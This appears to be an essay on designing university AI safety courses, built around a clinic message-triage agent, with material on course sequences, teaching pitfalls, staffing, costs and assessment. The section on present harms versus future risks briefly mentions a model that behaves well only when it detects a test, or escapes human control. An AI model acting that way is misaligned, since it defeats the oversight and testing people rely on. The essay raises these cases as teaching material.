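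Students should also study ethical questions outside AI. *Strategies for Operationalizing the CS2023 Society-Ethics-Profession Recommendations* (2024) describes an area called Society, Ethics, and the Profession, and a related unit within each of the other 16 areas. In the algorithms unit, ACM (2025) lists fairness, accountability, sustainability and differential privacy. This unit's time comes out of the hours for ethics, not algorithms. The ethics area itself includes ethical theories, faulty arguments and professional codes, according to ACM's *SEP CS Core*.

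A department could build a safety concentration within ACM's guidelines, because the *Executive Summary* (2024) leaves programmes free to choose which areas to teach in depth. It is less clear how closely universities follow the guidelines. Eaton and Epstein write that earlier editions heavily influenced courses worldwide, but Muzny and colleagues couldn't find documentation of any university applying them to its whole curriculum.

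### What a graduate should be able to do

The guidelines are mostly organised by topic, but a safety curriculum makes more sense if it starts from what graduates will have to do when an organisation wants to use an AI system. The comparison behind the Shibaura course covered recognising failures, testing for them and arguing for remedies, but deciding whether a system is ready for use requires more than that.

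| Ability | What the student has to do | What to learn first |
|---|---|---|
| State a requirement | Turn "safe" into a rule that somebody can check, and look for useless ways to satisfy it | Basic logic |
| Anticipate failure | List the ways in which the system, and the people around it, could cause harm | How models learn, in outline |
| Test for failure | Design and run a test, and explain what it can't show | Programming and probability |
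| Estimate risk | Combine the frequency of a failure with the harm it does, and state the uncertainty | Probability and statistics |
| Judge whose interests count | Find out who gains and who loses, and defend a decision | Ethical theories and argument |
| Know the law | Identify the rules that apply, who answers for harm, and when to ask a lawyer | No earlier course |
| Respond to an incident | Stop the harm, help the people it reached, keep the evidence and find the cause | The other six abilities |

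Suppose a clinic wants an AI agent to read patients' messages and book appointments. The clinic gets 500 messages a day, five of them urgent. "The agent must handle urgent messages safely" is too vague to test. A better rule is that a nurse must see, within five minutes, every message reporting a symptom on the clinic's emergency list.

An agent could satisfy this rule uselessly by forwarding every message to the nurse, so the clinic needs a second rule. It might allow the agent to forward at most 10% of the messages that aren't urgent. The nurse would then get up to 50 false alarms a day along with the five urgent messages.

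When students list possible failures, they should consider a patient who describes chest pain as an elephant sitting on their chest. They should also consider the nurse, who may open alerts more slowly after weeks in which ten out of eleven were false, a failure that students will miss if they study only the model.

To test the agent, students could write 200 urgent messages in English and translate them into Spanish. Suppose the agent misses 2 of the English messages (1%) and 14 of the Spanish ones (7%). If a tenth of the clinic's urgent messages are in Spanish, it will miss 1.6% overall, or about one message every 12 days. If one missed message in 20 leads to serious harm, a patient will be seriously harmed about every 250 days.

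The clinic could add a simple program that searches for emergency words and misses, say, 20% of urgent messages. If the two systems failed independently, both would miss 0.32% of urgent messages, or one every two months. But the message about the elephant contains no emergency word, so the word search would miss it. If the word search misses three quarters of the messages that the agent misses, both will miss 1.2%, or one every 17 days.

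*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) asks whether different alignment methods share failures. Students can measure how much two systems' failures overlap by running both on the same messages, but not by testing each one separately.

Spanish speakers also face seven times the risk that English speakers do, which the 1.6% average doesn't show. The clinic could delay the agent for everyone, or use it only for English messages and leave Spanish speakers in the slower queue. A student should be able to recommend one of these options and say who would be worse off under it. Laws on discrimination, privacy and medical software may rule out some options, so the student also needs to know which laws to look up.

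Finally, suppose an update stops the agent from forwarding anything for nine hours. Patients may still be waiting for help, so staff should first turn off the agent, read the messages it handled and call anyone in danger, while keeping the records that will show what went wrong. A student who starts by looking for the bug has made a mistake. The graded assignments at Stanford, Harvard and Shibaura don't seem to include an exercise like this.

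A course also has to grade these abilities. *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris, 2026) examined six courses in depth and found that skills such as communication and reasoning about the people a system affects often appeared in projects and discussions, but instructors rarely assessed them explicitly. Six courses are too few to represent the field, and three of them belong to a single AI degree.

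### What students need to learn first

Students can start on requirements, hazards, ethics and law in their first year. The technical abilities take longer:

- programming and probability → testing and risk estimation
- calculus, linear algebra and probability → machine learning → attacks, interpretability and oversight

Many students get stuck on the mathematics. Cowit and colleagues organised 32 online discussions among 202 experts on AI education, most of them from universities. Many of the experts considered linear algebra, calculus, probability, statistics and discrete mathematics essential for an AI degree, but some worried that students would give up before they reached any AI. A popular suggestion was a single "Math for AI" course, which would teach only what students need and let them use it in programs straight away.

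A student who takes calculus, linear algebra and probability one after another can't start machine learning until the fourth term. A course combining all three would let the same student start in the second. But students would write fewer proofs, and they need that practice for formal verification or a course like Toronto's. A department could teach the combined course to everyone and require traditional mathematics only for students who need that practice.

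These discussions are better evidence of which ideas are in circulation than of which ones work. Google's Gemini wrote the first summaries of what the experts said. The researchers compared samples with the transcripts, and one of them read every transcript, but they acknowledge some invented statements may remain. They also say their recommendations aren't established best practice.

### A sequence for computing students and a shorter one for policy students

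A university could cover all seven abilities with five courses. Computing students would take four of them and policy students three.

| Course | Year | Main content | Requires | Taken by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and failures | 2 | Writing requirements, hazard analysis, accident reports, competing interests | Nothing | Both |
| Testing and risk | 3 | Searching for failures, rare events, value of information | Programming, probability | Computing |
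| Safety of learned models | 3 | Attacks, learning from feedback, interpretability, oversight, one replication assignment | Machine learning, Testing and risk | Computing |
| AI law and policy | 3 | Regulation, liability, writing for officials | Requirements and failures | Policy |
| Joint project | 4 | One system from requirement to incident | All the earlier courses in the student's own sequence | Both |

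At three credits each, the computing student's courses total 12 credits, two more than the average AI major has for AI electives. They would fit if the degree accepted "Requirements and failures" as its ethics course. That is reasonable only if the course includes real ethics, such as whether the clinic may give Spanish speakers slower service.

The law and policy course could draw on Open Casebook's *A template syllabus*, which assumes no knowledge of AI. In its threat exercises, students pick a danger and identify what makes it more likely, who could change that, and what the law allows those people to do. They also write a memo to a particular official who could act on their proposal, then have ten minutes to pitch it.

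In that syllabus the memo counts for 30% of the grade, the exercises for 25%, and the pitch and a literature review for 15% each. Classmates score the pitch for clarity, persuasiveness, research and legal basis, so a good speaker could do well with a proposal that wouldn't work. The memo is a better test because half its marks depend on how well the proposal deals with the risk.

In the joint project, two computing students and two policy students would work together on a practice version of the clinic's agent, in which staff had planted several faults. One possible schedule is:

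1. **Weeks 1–4:** The computing students study the relevant law, while the policy students learn to read test results.
2. **Weeks 5–6:** Each team writes its requirements and a list of possible failures. Another team then tries to design a useless agent that satisfies the requirements.
3. **Weeks 7–9:** The teams test the agent and estimate the risk.
4. **Week 10:** Each team writes to the clinic's director, recommending whether to use the agent.
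5. **Week 11:** Staff release a faulty update without warning, and the teams have one afternoon to respond.
6. **Weeks 12–13:** The teams revise their recommendations. In an oral exam, each student explains work that teammates from the other subject did.

The oral exam is meant to stop policy students from leaving all the testing to the programmers. Zare and colleagues offer some support for a shared case. In their six courses, technical detail, social harms and professional skills fitted together best when a single case or project combined them.

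### A separate course or sessions throughout the degree

Amruth Kumar, who helped lead the CS2023 project, wants ethics in every part of computer science. In IT Brew's *Why Prof Amruth Kumar wants to make ethics unavoidable in computer science* (2024), he compares a company where 200 programmers all think about the effects of their work with one where a single ethics officer examines the product after it is finished. He expects the programmers to deal with more of the problems.

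Many of the experts Cowit and colleagues consulted agreed. Some had heard from graduates whose single ethics course or one-credit class had left them unprepared for their jobs. But the same experts said that they and their colleagues had little training in teaching ethics, and the studies of ethics course syllabi show that instructors often leave the subject until the last classes. Scattered sessions also leave little time for practice.

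Safety is another reason for a separate course, because hazard analysis is a skill that students improve by analysing several systems and finding out what they missed. Once they have learned it, teachers of other courses can use it without giving up much class time. A database teacher, for example, could ask students to write a program that deletes old records and list the ways it could fail. It would make sense to begin with a separate course and then add short exercises like this to technical courses, whose teachers could run them without a philosopher's help.

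### One broad course or several deep ones

Stanford offers one broad introduction and a long list of specialised courses. Few universities could offer as many. One of Cowit and colleagues' experts worked in a department with only three teachers, and a department of that size might manage a single safety course.

A broad course suits students who will take only one, and it lets others find out what they want to study next. But if it covers seven topics in 14 weeks, each gets only two weeks. In that time students can learn what importance sampling is, but probably not how to work out why their own estimate is wrong. Many will finish knowing the field's terms but with little ability to test anything. Harvard's students liked their broad seminar, but several wanted more technical work.

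A small department could get some of both by using one system for the whole term. Students who spend 14 weeks on the clinic's agent would still study requirements, attacks, fairness and law, without having to learn a new system for each topic. They would miss topics that the agent doesn't raise, such as how a robot avoids collisions. That seems acceptable if the alternative is to spend only two weeks on each topic.

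### Present harms or future risks first

Open Casebook starts with the catastrophes that AI might cause. In the philosophy course described in *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)*, students studied human extinction in the fourth week and technical alignment in the fourteenth. Students in such a course learn early why some researchers find the subject so urgent. This order also avoids the common mistake of leaving future risks for the last class and running out of time.

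The case for starting with present harms is that students can check the evidence. They can read a court judgment or run a biased model themselves, but they can't observe an AI system escaping human control. A student who has learned to assess claims about existing systems is better prepared to assess forecasts.

Students may wrongly expect future failures to resemble present ones. If the clinic's agent misses an urgent message, somebody will probably find out when the patient calls. But a model that behaves well only when it detects a test may fail without anyone noticing.

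Teachers can introduce future risks by starting from an existing failure and changing one assumption at a time. If the failure involved an AI agent at a clinic, they could ask what would happen if the same agent served every clinic in the country, if it handled too many messages for anyone to check its decisions, or if it could tell when staff were testing it. Students would then see which of their methods stop working, and would have a reason to study future risks that doesn't depend on trusting the teacher.

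### Stable principles or current papers

CeSIA's *AI Safety is Challenging*, a chapter of an online textbook, calls the field "pre-paradigmatic" because researchers disagree about the core problems and the main threats. A teacher who covered only settled knowledge would leave out much of what researchers argue about.

Current papers go out of date quickly. Eaton and Epstein's colleagues wanted guidelines that would last ten years, but large language models and other generative systems came into wide use in the 18 months between the first draft and the final version. One expert in Cowit and colleagues' paper has to update an AI course every year, and another warned that any curriculum a teacher finds is probably already out of date.

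Some of the material changes very slowly. For example, the number of successful tests needed to rule out a given failure rate is the same for a language model as for a brake. In Safety of learned models, a teacher could keep nine of the 13 weeks the same each year and choose the readings for the other four shortly before term. Assignments can also stay the same, with each year's students looking for failures in a new model.

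Teachers should distinguish settled material, such as the mathematics of testing, from unsettled material, such as a list of the greatest dangers from AI, even if that list appears in a textbook.

### How teaching AI safety can go wrong

*Failure Modes of Teaching AI Safety* lists five problems. Angelou, who designed the philosophy course, wrote it later, before teaching AI safety for the fourth time. She says most of the problems hadn't come up in her own classes, so they are an experienced teacher's warnings and don't show how often courses fail.

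The most serious risk is that students will decide alignment is a lost cause. If a teacher presents the problem as extremely hard and the time as short, disaster can seem inevitable. Angelou recommends describing the work people are already doing on alignment and governance, and how students could join it. She also planned to discuss proposals to pause AI development.

This can help students who feel powerless, but a list of research projects doesn't show that any of them will work. Teachers shouldn't make the prospects sound better than they believe they are. They can explain that experts disagree widely about the danger, and give students problems they can make progress on within a term. A student who finds and fixes one of the clinic agent's faults learns that some failures are preventable.

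Students can also become more excited about what AI can do than about making it safe. Angelou sees this mostly in people with technical backgrounds who like building things. Her remedy is to explain the conceptual problem clearly, with many examples and in industry terms. A course could also give these students something to build, such as a tool that searches for failures.

A sudden claim that AI threatens humanity will confuse students who know nothing about the field's history. So Angelou covers the dispute between *symbolic AI*, in which programmers write down facts and rules, and *connectionism*, in which networks learn from examples.

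Some students will ask why the class is discussing alignment when existing software is already racist or sexist. Angelou suggests presenting such software as a present-day form of misalignment, so that ethics and safety aren't set against each other. This works well when a company wanted fair software and got biased software instead. But a teacher who also calls biased software misaligned when it does what the company wanted may seem to be avoiding the student's objection.

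The last problem is that a course may not lead to further study or action. Angelou recommends connecting the material to students' own subjects and suggesting further courses, careers or activism. Such suggestions are useful as long as grades don't depend on whether students agree that AI safety is important.

One commenter on her first syllabus noticed a problem that isn't on her list: nearly all the required readings came from a similar point of view. The commenter wanted students to be able to distinguish undisputed facts from guesses and from views that the teacher holds confidently but colleagues would reject. Another suggested assigning critics such as Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts the danger. Others answered that many well-known criticisms are weak, and that making students refute bad arguments could feel like gloating. The strongest criticisms therefore make better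 readings than the most famous ones, and a teacher could ask a sceptical colleague to choose them.

### Teachers

The two sequences need five courses a year and a second teacher for the joint project. Finding those teachers may be harder than designing the courses. Cowit and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 95% of the responding computing departments named a shortage of teachers as the main obstacle to offering more AI courses. The survey covered only departments that award many degrees, and only 56 of 149 responded. Smaller departments probably have more trouble, since experts from those departments described losing new staff to better-paid jobs.

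Safety courses need teachers with unusual combinations of knowledge. Few people can teach importance sampling, lead a discussion of discrimination and explain who is liable for an accident. Two teachers from different departments could share a course, but some experts complained of "academic territoriality", and universities may not give both teachers full credit for the work.

Guest speakers can fill some gaps. Harvard's seminar showed how much students value them and how easily companies that build frontier models can end up supplying most of them. A department with fewer contacts might depend on whichever company offers to help. It could instead invite a hospital safety officer, an accident investigator or a lawyer for injured patients, who would know more about the clinic's problems than most AI researchers do.

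### Computing costs and grants

Students also need access to models. With Harvard's limit of about $500 per final project, a class of 60 working in teams of four would spend at most $7,500 a year. Most of Harvard's students spent much less, but overspending is a risk. Some of Cowit and colleagues' experts had students who feared accidentally spending $10,000 on rented computers, and others had seen one project use up the whole class's allowance in a weekend. A fixed limit for each team would prevent both problems.

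A university can buy its own machines instead, which lets students experiment without worrying about the bill and keeps confidential data on campus. It then needs staff to maintain them, and companies often hire those staff away. Free credits from an AI company avoid the expense, but a course that relies on them may have to change its assignments when the offer ends. Students may also hesitate to publish serious faults in their sponsor's model. Teachers can reduce these problems by using models from at least two companies, plus one that the university can run itself.

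Some charities pay for new courses. Under Open Philanthropy's *Course Development Grants*, a mid-career academic could expect about $30,000 to $50,000 for costs such as a summer's salary or time off from other teaching, with up to $10,000 for guest speakers. In March 2026 the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, was still inviting applications that could include courses and seminars, according to *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice from CSDE, a research centre at the University of Washington. One of the funder's grantmakers has also invited applications from academics who want to run their own version of Harvard's seminar.

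Copying a seminar saves a new teacher months of planning, and the grant can pay for the remaining work. But a grant for one course doesn't create a permanent post, so the course may end when the teacher leaves. The funder also has its own aims. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) describes a related programme that aims to bring new people into work on the risks of very powerful AI. A university that accepts such money should still judge the course by what students can do at the end.

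### Assignments that AI tools can complete

A student with a good AI tool can now produce a hazard analysis, a policy memo or the code for a replication without understanding much of it. A high mark for the finished work is therefore weaker evidence of ability than it used to be.

*Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis* (Geng, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 American courses that require students to use AI tools. Of the 14 that graded by percentages, 12 included a project, which typically counted for half the grade. Only three had any supervised assessment. It also cites a 2026 survey by an ACM task force, in which many instructors elsewhere reported giving less weight to take-home work and more to supervised exams. Others had turned to oral exams or to grading how students reached their results.

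Each method has drawbacks. Fifteen-minute oral exams take 15 hours for a class of 60 and 50 hours for a class of 200. Asking students to record their prompts and decisions takes less staff time, but an AI tool can write a convincing record too. Programs marketed as AI-writing detectors are worse, because they lead to false accusations. If one wrongly flags 2% of honest reports, a class of 100 honest students who each write five will face about ten false accusations. Some experts worried that such programs would flag second-language writers more often.

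Safety courses have a good alternative, because checking a machine's work is part of the subject. A teacher could use an AI tool to write a hazard analysis for the clinic, then delete two important failures and add one that can't happen. Students would then have 40 minutes in class to correct it without AI tools. They could use the tools freely in the project, where the joint exam would test whether they understood the result.

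The exercise, the readings and the models that students test all need updating every year. A company may withdraw a model in the middle of a term, so teachers should keep a copy of one they can run themselves. Cowit and colleagues' experts described doing this kind of work at weekends and in the summer, without pay, while their universities based promotion mainly on grants and publications. A department that wants to keep its safety courses current will have to count updating them as part of a teacher's job.
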